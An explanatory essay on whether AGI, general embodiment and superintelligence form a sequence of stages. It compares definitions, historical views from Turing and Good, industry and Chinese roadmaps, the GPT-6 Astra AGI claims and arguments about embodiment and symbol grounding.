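# General intelligence, general embodiment and superintelligence as stages of AI development

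## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. Many accounts of AI development go straight from AGI to superintelligence, but some writers put general embodiment in between. General embodiment, short for artificial general embodiment, is the ability to do most physical tasks a person can do, using robots, in unfamiliar places and without special training for each task. The stage claim is that AGI, general embodiment and superintelligence arrive in that order.

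A care home can illustrate all three stages. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines one in 2036 where humanoid robots carry coffee from the kitchen, restock cupboards, collect laundry and make a bed when a resident asks. Those robots have general embodiment if the same machine could cope in a different home the next day. An AGI in the same building might be only a program in the office. It could draw up the staff rota, settle invoices, write to families and learn a new payroll system about as well as an ordinary clerk, but be unable to lift a cup. Superintelligence would affect the residents' medicine, because a superintelligent system working on dementia would make more progress in one year than a whole research field would in ten.

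### AGI and superintelligence

The comparison with a whole research field comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, they use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models far outdo people at many things but fall short on breadth.

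Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence much higher. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each beat humans in only one domain, so neither counts. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and it must finish perhaps ten or more times faster. The experts are limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a large enough group with no limit on its tools could solve any problem by first building an ASI to solve it. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes no difference to the result. They preferred the 2010 comparison, partly because the stricter test could lead readers to conclude that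 humans would be obsolete, when humans would still be needed to put the system to uses they found worthwhile.

Other writers use the same terms for less capable machines. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's web page, uses "superintelligence" for a machine at the level of a human expert in practically any field, and its definition of AGI includes the ability to act on the physical world. Under Genewein and colleagues' definitions, a machine that matched experts in every field without surpassing them in any would fall between AGI and ASI. A forecast that superintelligence is five years away can therefore refer to very different machines.

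Behind these informal terms stands a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*. It scores an agent π by its average success over every task that a computer could in principle pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, where AGI and ASI are two widely separated regions without exact thresholds. An environment is anything that receives actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a chess server, or a kitchen if a computer could simulate it. The measure therefore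 includes physical tasks without requiring the agent to have a body.

Whether AGI is still to come also depends on the definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society then compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar interactive environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

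### Embodiment, grounding and general embodiment

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Hannas, Chang and colleagues, in *China's Embodied AI*, describe embodied AI as artificial intelligence integrated with physical systems such as robots, drones and vehicles. But the Chinese effort they report on includes virtual bodies, and it aims at intelligence that develops through the interaction of body, brain and environment. Godin-Dubois, Weissl and Miras (2024), in *Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures*, also accept a simulated world. They want embodiment to provide diverse experience that promotes general behaviour, and a good simulator can supply some of that.

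*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) names four essential components of an embodied agent: perception, action, memory and learning. A body alone is therefore not enough. A security camera does not qualify because it doesn't act on what it detects, nor does a washing machine, which acts on the world but doesn't learn from it.

Grounding is the link between symbols and things outside them that gives the symbols meaning and allows them to be checked. A person who says "the cup is hot" can check by touching the cup, but a program trained only on text cannot. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how such a program's words could mean anything. *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes the strong form of the critique, which holds that computers work on abstractions of the world encoded in language, and that these have no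 content for a machine without a body. The paper disputes this for embeddings, the lists of numbers that modern systems use to represent words and objects. Systems learn their embeddings, and the learning preserves properties of objects and relations among them, whereas codes assigned by hand do not.

Grounding and embodiment often go together, but a system can have one without much of the other, as five familiar kinds of machine show.

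| System | Senses and acts through | Embodied? | What its symbols can be checked against | General embodiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Text in, text out | No | Text by humans, and the user's replies | No |
| Software agent with tools | Files, web pages, other programs | No | What happens when a command runs | No |
| Agent in a physics simulator | Simulated limbs and cameras | Yes, simulated | The simulator's rules, which only approximate real physics | No, unless its skills carry over to real places |
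| Factory arm | Motors and sensors at one workstation | Yes, physical | Very little, since it follows a fixed routine and hardly uses symbols | No |
| Household robot | Cameras, touch sensors, hands, wheels or legs | Yes, physical | The objects it names and handles | Only if it can do most physical tasks in homes it has never seen |

The software agent is hard to classify. It perceives, acts and remembers, and its actions can have physical results, as when it orders a spare part or books a laboratory. If it writes a program that crashes, it learns something it could not have learned by rereading its own text. This is a narrow form of grounding, and it requires no body. The factory arm, by contrast, has a strong and precise body but does nothing general with it.

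General embodiment thus depends on how wide a range of tasks a machine can perform. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), a review by Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun, divides it into five levels modelled on the levels of autonomous driving. At L1, the lowest level, a robot reliably performs one well-defined task, such as grasping an object. Wang and Sun assign a machine's level by the kinds of input and output it can handle, its humanlike cognitive abilities, how quickly it responds, and how well it generalises to new situations.

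"Artificial general embodiment" is not an established term, and the closest common one, "embodied AGI", has a slightly different meaning. Embodied AGI is a single system with a general mind and a capable body, whereas general embodiment is the physical ability alone, regardless of the system's intellect. A system can have either general intelligence or general embodiment without the other. Godin-Dubois and colleagues propose "Artificial General Creatures", pet-like robotic or virtual agents with a wide enough range of abilities to sustain themselves, and grant that such a creature could not write a poem. Similarly, a robot might be able to clean any house in the country but not help with a tax return.

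### Turing's two routes and Good's ultraintelligent machine

The choice between starting from thought and starting from a body is as old as the field. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing imagined replacing a man part by part with machinery: television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, wheels, and motors to handle objects. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to build a "brain" with little or no body and set it to work on games such as chess, languages, translation, codebreaking and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, since it is the most human, but he feared that it depended too heavily on sense organs and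 movement.

Two years later, at the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) was less sure where to begin. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought both should be tried.

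The second route requires less of a body than it seems to, since Turing wanted a channel between the machine and a teacher but did not insist on hands. He planned to write a simple program for a child's mind and then educate it. He remarked that this pupil would have no legs and could not go out to fill the coal scuttle, but he thought legs and eyes did not matter much. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Turing also guessed that most of the brain's storage holds visual impressions and that only a small fraction serves the higher kinds of thinking.

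Neither route was a plan for superintelligence, although the paper contains a hint of one. Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a pile below critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, and most minds respond similarly to a new idea. A few are "supercritical", so one idea sets off a whole theory of further ideas. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

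In his 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Good compared the machine with one brilliant individual, a much lower bar than the research field that Genewein and colleagues have in mind. His definition also covers only intellectual activities, so a machine could meet it without being able to handle physical objects. The definition leaves open whether a machine without that ability could build its successors.

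### The stage claim and the bridge claim

Good's sequence has no intermediate stage involving robots, but recent versions include the physical world. The best-known comes from Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In a September 2025 keynote, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence. AI first learns from humans through the text they have put online. It then assists humans by using tools and acting in the digital and physical worlds, the stage Wu said the industry had reached. Finally, it improves itself and surpasses humans. zhangxinyue (2025) labels the stages intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI.

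In Wu's account, AI reaches the last stage through data and the ability to learn from it unaided. He argued that people have already summarised most of today's models' information about the physical world, and that AI needs the raw data to go beyond people. His example was a carmaker that plans next year's model from customer surveys, when an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a better car. That example doesn't require a robot, because sensors in the cars could collect the data. Wu was speaking at a cloud-computing conference held by his company, Alibaba, whose business depends on customers' growing demand for data and computing. He presented the sequence as a vision and gave no evidence for the order of the stages.

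The stronger claim, the bridge claim, is that general embodiment is needed for superintelligence or is the main thing that brings it about. Uzwyshyn comes close to this claim in *Embodied Intelligence*, an essay on a personal website, arguing that the path to superintelligence runs "through the body" and not through larger models trained on text. Part of that conclusion follows from Uzwyshyn's definition of superintelligence as a stage at which AI discovers strategies *in the physical world* that are superior to human intuition. Any system that meets this definition has to deal with the physical world somehow. Under the definition of Genewein and colleagues, the bridge claim has to be argued for. Even Uzwyshyn's roadmap starts the machine in a virtual nursery, with simulated embodiment that falls far short of a robot that can work in any house.

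Both claims differ from a more common one, that AGI itself needs a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis, and Tan and Jaiswal's *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* argues for it outright. If this claim is right, some form of embodiment comes before AGI or together with it. General embodiment could still come later, since a machine might need some body to think but still take many more years to become good at housework.

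The stage claim is about when these developments happen, and the bridge claim is about what causes them. Suppose that capable household robots go on sale in 2032, some years after AGI, and that superintelligence follows in 2036 from software research that made no use of them. Only the stage claim would be true. Now suppose that robots learn to do nearly all physical work before any system reaches AGI, and that what they learn later proves necessary for superintelligence. Only the bridge claim would be true. Both claims would be false if superintelligence appeared while robots were still failing in unfamiliar kitchens.

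## What it means to call them stages

People who call AGI, general embodiment and superintelligence stages may mean one of four things: that the later stage includes the earlier one by definition, that the earlier one happens to come first, that the later one cannot occur without it, or that the earlier one causes the later one. The stage claim requires only that the stages arrive in the right order, but the bridge claim requires that the earlier one be necessary for the later one or cause it. Writers often use evidence for one of these readings to support another.

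### Four readings of the sequence

On the definition reading, the order follows from what the words mean, so no experiment is needed to establish it. If "superintelligence" means being better than people at everything they do, including plumbing and nursing, then every superintelligent system can do physical work. A definition that left out physical work would remove that order, even though the machines would be the same.

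The date reading concerns only when each stage arrives, not whether a later stage requires an earlier one. Most people learn to ride a bicycle before they learn to drive, but someone who has never cycled can still pass a driving test. Forecasts and test results are evidence about these dates.

The necessity reading is much stronger because it rules out every route to superintelligence without general embodiment. It does not imply that general embodiment is enough to produce superintelligence. A single superintelligence without capable robots would refute this reading, so establishing it would require explaining why no system can become superintelligent without general embodiment.

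On the cause reading, each stage actually helps bring about the next. A cause need not be necessary: rain can be what wets a street on a given day, even though a burst pipe could also have done it. Similarly, robots might help bring about superintelligence by supplying data that speeds up AI research, even if software research alone would have reached it later.

If general embodiment is necessary for superintelligence, or causes it, then it comes first. But it could also come first without contributing to superintelligence. It could even be necessary by definition without being a cause. Suppose superintelligence is defined to include physical work, and a brilliant program without a body designs the first capable robots. The program would count as superintelligent once its robots worked, even though they had contributed nothing to its intellect.

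Arguments for embodiment often shift between these readings. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence. It argues in part that a system with rich senses and limbs, and unlimited chances to explore, will attain extensive intellectual capabilities. This causal claim, if true, would show that the right kind of body is enough for intelligence, but other routes might still exist. The survey also holds that an embodied system necessarily acts on its own goals, but a factory arm has a body and only repeats its routine.

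A reader of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* argued the opposite, that putting a language model into a robot would make it more useful but no smarter. The reader's example was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who lost the use of his body but remained as intelligent as before. Alan Thompson, who writes the page, asked in reply whether anything could deal with a new physical situation without a body. He also pointed out that IQ tests for children include blocks and toys. Both points depend on the definition, which counts physical situations among the things intelligence must handle.

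Thompson also observed that Hawking had full use of his body for more than two decades before his illness weakened it. This is a better reply, because those years may have helped to form his mind. His case alone cannot settle the matter, though, because we cannot know how his mind would have developed without them. If early bodily experience did matter, that would mean some embodiment comes before general intelligence, not that robots come between AGI and superintelligence.

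### A map with two axes

To compare the readings on a simple map, let *c* be a system's cognitive ability and *p* its physical ability, both scaled so that 1 is the level of a typical person. A system becomes an AGI at *c* = 1 and reaches general embodiment at *p* = 1. For easy arithmetic, let superintelligence begin at *c* = 8, though Genewein and colleagues' bar of a whole research field working for ten years is surely higher. All the numbers below are invented.

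| Path | Successive positions (*c*, *p*) | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Stage claim | (0.6, 0.2), (1, 0.4), (3, 1), (8, 2) | AGI, general embodiment, superintelligence |
| Software first | (0.6, 0.2), (1, 0.3), (8, 0.6), (20, 1) | AGI, superintelligence, general embodiment |
| Body first | (0.3, 0.5), (0.6, 1), (1, 1.2), (8, 3) | General embodiment, AGI, superintelligence |

On a graph with *c* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical axis, AI development under the stage claim would cross the AGI border at a low value of *p*, then rise above *p* = 1 before reaching *c* = 8. On the software-first path, *p* stays low until development is well inside the superintelligence region, while on the body-first path *p* rises early and *c* increases later.

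Read as definitions, the stages set the borders on the map. Read as dates, they describe the path that AI development actually takes across it. The necessity reading says that no system can have *c* of at least 8 while *p* is still below 1. The causal reading concerns whether a rise in *p* makes *c* grow faster.

Suppose an AI reaches *c* = 1 in year 0 and its cognitive ability then doubles every year, so that *c* = 2^*t* after *t* years. If robots don't affect it, it reaches *c* = 8 in year 3. We can compare three rules for how robots affect the AI, with the robots attaining general embodiment in either year 2 or year 10.

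| Effect of general robots on cognitive progress | Superintelligence if robots arrive in year 2 | Superintelligence if robots arrive in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| They halve the doubling time to six months | Year 2.5 | Year 3 |
| *c* cannot rise above 4 until they exist | Year 3 | Year 11 |

When the robots arrive in year 2, all three rules produce the order that the stage claim predicts. The histories with no effect and with an absolute barrier are identical in every year. In the barrier case, the AI reaches the ceiling of 4 just as the robots lift it, so nobody would notice the ceiling. The rules produce different histories only if the robots are late, and then the difference is eight years. Because we can observe only one history, the order in which the three stages arrive could not show that robots were the bridge. Supporters of the bridge claim need evidence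 of a mechanism, such as a kind of knowledge that software can obtain only through robots.

The map also makes the borders look sharper than they are, because it combines thousands of tasks into each axis. Suppose a system scores 3, 3, 3 and 0.2 on four equally important cognitive tasks. Its average is 2.3, well above human level. It beats people on three of the four tasks, so it is an AGI under a definition that requires most tasks, but it falls far short under one that requires every task.

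*A Definition of AGI* (2025) comes close to the strictest of these rules. It compares AI with a well-educated adult, using test batteries that psychologists give to people, and counts only a score of 100 percent as AGI. It scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent across ten cognitive domains. These totals don't show how uneven the models' abilities were. Both models were proficient in domains that draw on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories.

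Physical ability is just as uneven. In results that Thompson collected in July 2026, Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots, succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36 percent of the time at screwing one in. A developer could therefore spend years moving into one stage, task by task, and start moving into the next before it finishes.

Some researchers would replace the boundaries between stages with finer measures. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions of general intelligence, including one that treats it as a "multidimensional scorecard" with separate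 entries for topics, tasks, languages and other dimensions. On such a scorecard, a stage is only a rough name for a period in which many entries pass the human level.

### Definitions that settle the order

Thompson's countdown treats physical ability as part of AGI. His milestones for matching the median human include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture, and a machine that cannot do such things is not yet an AGI by his definition. General embodiment therefore cannot come after AGI, so it is no longer a separate stage between AGI and superintelligence. In July 2026 Thompson put the countdown at 98 percent, with the furniture test still unmet.

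Because of this choice, Thompson can add superhuman achievements to his superintelligence checklist while AGI still requires a robot that can assemble a bookcase. In 2026 he has updated the checklist more often than the AGI countdown, because AI systems keep making new discoveries. This is consistent with the map, where *c* has passed 1 in many places and *p* has not, and it looks paradoxical only because the word "AGI" covers both axes.

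The coffee test requires less. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes it as the idea that a machine reaches AGI when it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. People often attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot would need a body that can cope with an unfamiliar place, but it might pass and still be unable to change a bed. People have long mixed mental and physical tasks in this way. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car.

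Most definitions of AGI concentrate on cognitive tasks, as The Decoder notes. The most influential scheme of this kind is the "levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in *Position* (2023). One of their principles, summarised on the web page *Levels of AGI*, is that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They add that a system may still need embodiment to build the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. A body may therefore be necessary for developing AGI, even though their definition does not require physical ability.

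The same choice arises for superintelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) reproduces the levels in a table where the top general level, artificial superintelligence, outperforms all humans. The column for general systems covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a superintelligence on this scale could have no body.

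Genewein and colleagues define AGI by cognitive tasks, but their definition of superintelligence is broader. It requires a system to outperform large groups of experts at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which, read literally, includes surgery, farming and roof repair. A narrower reading, limited to cognitive tasks, fits the rest of their work better, because they informally describe superintelligence as more "cognitively capable" than large organisations and leave predictions about general robotics out of scope. On the literal reading, superintelligence could not arrive before general embodiment, so the definitions alone would rule out the software-first path. They would still not guarantee the order in the stage claim, because robots could reach general embodiment before any system became an AGI.

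*Physical AI* (2026) instead gives the embodied goal its own name, "Physical AGI". To qualify, a system must act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies. When its knowledge runs out, it must acquire new competence without being redesigned for each task. Mastering more tasks is not enough, because good performance may come from extensive earlier training. Naming the two goals separately leaves open whether ordinary AGI would arrive before or after Physical AGI, which only evidence could settle.

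### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

The announcements that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 used these definitions. Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, for the second time that year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out. The title refers to his commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Greg Brockman was vaguer about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the model before it or the one after.

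The AGI Society gathered the available results for Astra, and they are strong. The model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration, building a model of the environment, setting goals and planning among the abilities this benchmark tests. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen needs these abilities too, but Astra showed them without handling physical objects.

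The society also listed older proposed tests of general intelligence, some of which require a body. These include the coffee test and the robot student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do and earns a degree. None of the society's scores for Astra comes from a physical robot, and the society noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

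Whether Astra is an AGI therefore depends on the axis. There is a good case that it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is all that Genewein and colleagues require. Under Thompson's definition it is not an AGI, because the evidence includes no physical work. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which Information Age quotes as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", falls between the two. Much paid work is physical, such as building, nursing and delivery, so whether Astra qualifies depends on how one counts that work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that deciding what counts as economically valuable is a value judgement.

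Other objections concern how many gaps a general system may have. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such gaps would count against Astra only if AGI had to match people at everything. Some critics may also demand abilities beyond what AGI requires. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet on AI progress, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objected that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given up on drawing a border at all, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that people at the company talk more about a continuous ramp of superintelligence.

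If Huang and Brockman are right about the cognitive axis, AGI came before general embodiment, as the stage claim predicts. The software-first path predicts the same order, because the two paths separate only after AGI. Astra's arrival would then count against the body-first order but leave open whether capable robots or superintelligence will come next.

The case also raises the question of whether a single system or the whole field passes through the stages. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society stressed that a more capable internal model had found the proof, and that Astra had formalised and verified it. Combining the achievements of different systems can make one of them look more general than it is. Robots could create the same confusion, since one company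 might build an AGI and another a household robot that runs on much simpler software. The field would then have reached both stages without any single machine having done so. That is enough for the stage claim, which is about the order of events. An argument that bodily experience makes a mind more intelligent requires both abilities in the same system, or at least some way for the robot's experience to reach the AGI.

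### Where the roadmaps put the body

Published roadmaps differ widely on where physical ability belongs, and none of the five below has exactly the order of the stage claim.

| Roadmap | Sequence | Place of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman AI | Outside the scale |
| Hans Moravec, 1999 | Robots with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human | Present from the start |
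| Nvidia, 2025 | Perception AI, generative AI, agentic AI, physical AI | Last |
| Alibaba, 2025 | AI learns from people, assists them, then surpasses them | In the middle, together with digital tools |
| China's embodied route to AGI | Embodied systems of rising grade, ending in AGI | Before AGI |

Morris and colleagues built a scale for grading AI systems, so it does not predict the path AI development will take. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe a sequence over time, from narrow AI through broad AI to AGI. Their stages differ in how a system learns. In the first it learns from data that people have labeled, in the second it learns from raw text, and in the third it develops without human help. Embodied AI appears in their plan only as a future application.

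Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the opposite order. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he forecast four generations of universal robots, about a decade apart. The first, around 2010, would have a lizard's abilities and do simple chores. The second, with a mouse's abilities, would learn from experience, and the third, with a monkey's, would rehearse its actions in a mental model of the world. Only the fourth, around 2040, would reason like a person, and Moravec expected its descendants to surpass human reasoning. He took this order from evolution, which produced animals that sense and move long before it produced abstract thought. But evolution's order describes only one lineage, and AI has not followed it, since by 2026 programs were solving research problems in mathematics while robots still struggled with light bulbs.

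Nvidia's sequence, which Huang presented at the CES trade show in January 2025, begins with AI that recognises images and speech. This is followed by AI that generates content, agents that carry out tasks on computers, and physical AI, meaning robots and self-driving vehicles. The sequence describes successive waves of products that run on Nvidia's chips. Together with Huang's later statements about AGI, it gives the first two steps of the stage claim, that general intelligence is here and that robots come next. But it ends with robots, so it cannot support the idea that robots lead to superintelligence.

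Eddie Wu's sequence for Alibaba is the closest match, because AI acts in the physical world in the stage before superintelligence. But acting in the physical world is a much weaker condition than general embodiment, and a factory robot with a good planner might meet it. Commentary on the speech also labels that middle stage "AGI", which places physical action inside general intelligence instead of after it.

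China's embodied route has the most institutional support. Hannas and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in December 2025, traced official backing for embodied AI to at least 2023. In May of that year, a Beijing city government plan for general AI listed embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide for grading embodied intelligence, and its final grade, G5, is AGI. The Premier's annual work report first included embodied intelligence in March 2025, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee made it a target for faster development.

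Chinese scientists and institutions disagree about how strongly embodied intelligence is linked to AGI. A national conference in March 2025 concluded that it is "an important technical path" to AGI, which allows for other paths. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three: large models trained on data, embodied models and brain emulation. Lu Cewu and Wang He go further and call the lack of physical interaction in large models a bottleneck on the way to AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences makes the strongest claim, that embodied intelligence is the only way to develop AI sustainably. *Toward Embodied AGI*, by Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun, says that embodied AI is widely thought to be either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition.

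Hannas and colleagues document beliefs and spending, and neither shows that AGI needs a body. China also has reasons to build robots even if AGI doesn't need one. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). If China reaches AGI through robots, that will show that robots are one way to reach it. If a laboratory reached AGI with software alone, that would refute the claim that AGI needs a body, but China's investment in robots could still pay off in its factories.

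## Does general intelligence already need a body?

Some of the scientists behind China's embodied route believe that AGI itself needs a body, as do several roboticists and cognitive scientists elsewhere. If they are right, the three-stage order is wrong from its first stage, because no program can become an AGI before it has a body. The order would still partly hold if a crude simulated body were enough, since general embodiment could come after AGI. But if AGI needs a body like a person's, robots would have to be well on the way to general embodiment before any system reached AGI.

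Some definitions of AGI include housework, but the more substantial claim is that even cognitive AGI, a system that can do most mental work as well as a typical person, would need a body to learn with.

### An argument with four premises

The modern form of this claim owes most to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed that a machine needs only to manipulate symbols in the right way to be intelligent. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, opposed this with the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. Its builders must connect it to the world through sensors and motors instead of typing in a description. A year later, Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, based a new approach to AI on two principles, situatedness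 and embodiment. A situated robot responds directly to its surroundings instead of to a prepared description. Brooks still defends the idea, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that he recently republished a 2011 paper, "The Case for Embodied Intelligence".

Other writers have added reasons of their own. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

- Every general intelligence we know of has a body.
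- Symbols have no meaning until something grounds them.
- Only a body can ground them.
- An agent learns what causes what by acting, and acting takes a body.

The grounding argument requires both that symbols need grounding and that only a body can provide it. If either claim is false, the argument fails. The claim about causes supports the same conclusion independently. The observation about known intelligences cannot prove that a body is necessary, but people who expect an exception need to explain why there would be one.

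### The intelligences we know

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop in August 2025, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It calls humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may be crucial. The only agents that everybody agrees are intelligent have bodies. If intelligence means adaptive behaviour that helps an organism to learn, survive and reproduce, then octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees have it too, and their more complex behaviour is on a continuum with ours. Paolo and colleagues also stress that every known form of intelligence is embodied. Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, adds that brains have always evolved inside bodies that had to survive.

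All this is true of natural intelligence, but it is weak evidence about machines. Evolution works on organisms, so it could never have produced a mind without a body, even if such a mind is possible. Every intelligent animal also needs oxygen, but that doesn't show that an AGI would need it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) offers another explanation of the pattern. Animals need intelligence because staying alive is a difficult, long-running goal in an environment that keeps changing. A sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment might be just as hard.

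The pattern may also have its first exception in GPT-6 Astra, which is arguably already an AGI in the cognitive sense but has no body of its own. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, written some months before Astra's release, already allowed that language models may show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggested that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. This distinction protects the premise only if actual general intelligence can do something that the simulated kind cannot. Lifelong learning is the best candidate, because people keep learning from each day's events, whereas using a language model doesn't change its weights. But engineers might remove this memory limitation without building a body.

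### Do symbols need grounding?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *I, Large Language Model* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells his illustration, in which somebody tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition is also in Chinese, so the learner never finds out what any word means. Harnad was extending an earlier argument by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person producing sensible Chinese answers by following rules for matching symbols, without understanding any Chinese.

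In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) writes that a program without senses can connect the word "apple" only with other words. Somebody who has handled apples also connects it with thousands of facts that people rarely put into words, such as how the stems curve and how the bitterness changes as the fruit ripens. Goertzel thinks people could in principle write all of this down, but only with enormous labour.

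If an ungrounded program lacks some knowledge, as Goertzel worries, it should make mistakes. But if its words are not about anything at all, as Harnad worries, it might still give perfect answers. In his later *Language writ large*, Harnad argues that language models perform remarkably well despite having no sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that constraints built into human language at a large scale account for some of their apparent coherence. An AGI in the cognitive sense has to perform tasks, so a lack of meaning that never affected its performance would not disqualify it.

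Philosophers have long doubted that thought is possible without the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Aristotle's claim that the soul never thinks without an image, and finds similar views in Aquinas and Hume. Chalmers argues that a thinker with no senses is possible in principle, but that its thinking would have significant limits. It could do mathematics and logic, but could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle. AI researchers also disagree. At a public debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, Yann LeCun, then at Meta AI, argued that language models need sensory grounding to mean and understand things, and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google argued that they do not.

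Experiments can test whether a lack of grounding makes a difference. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* recommends comparing the concepts of ungrounded models with those of grounded ones. If the concepts don't measurably differ, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand.

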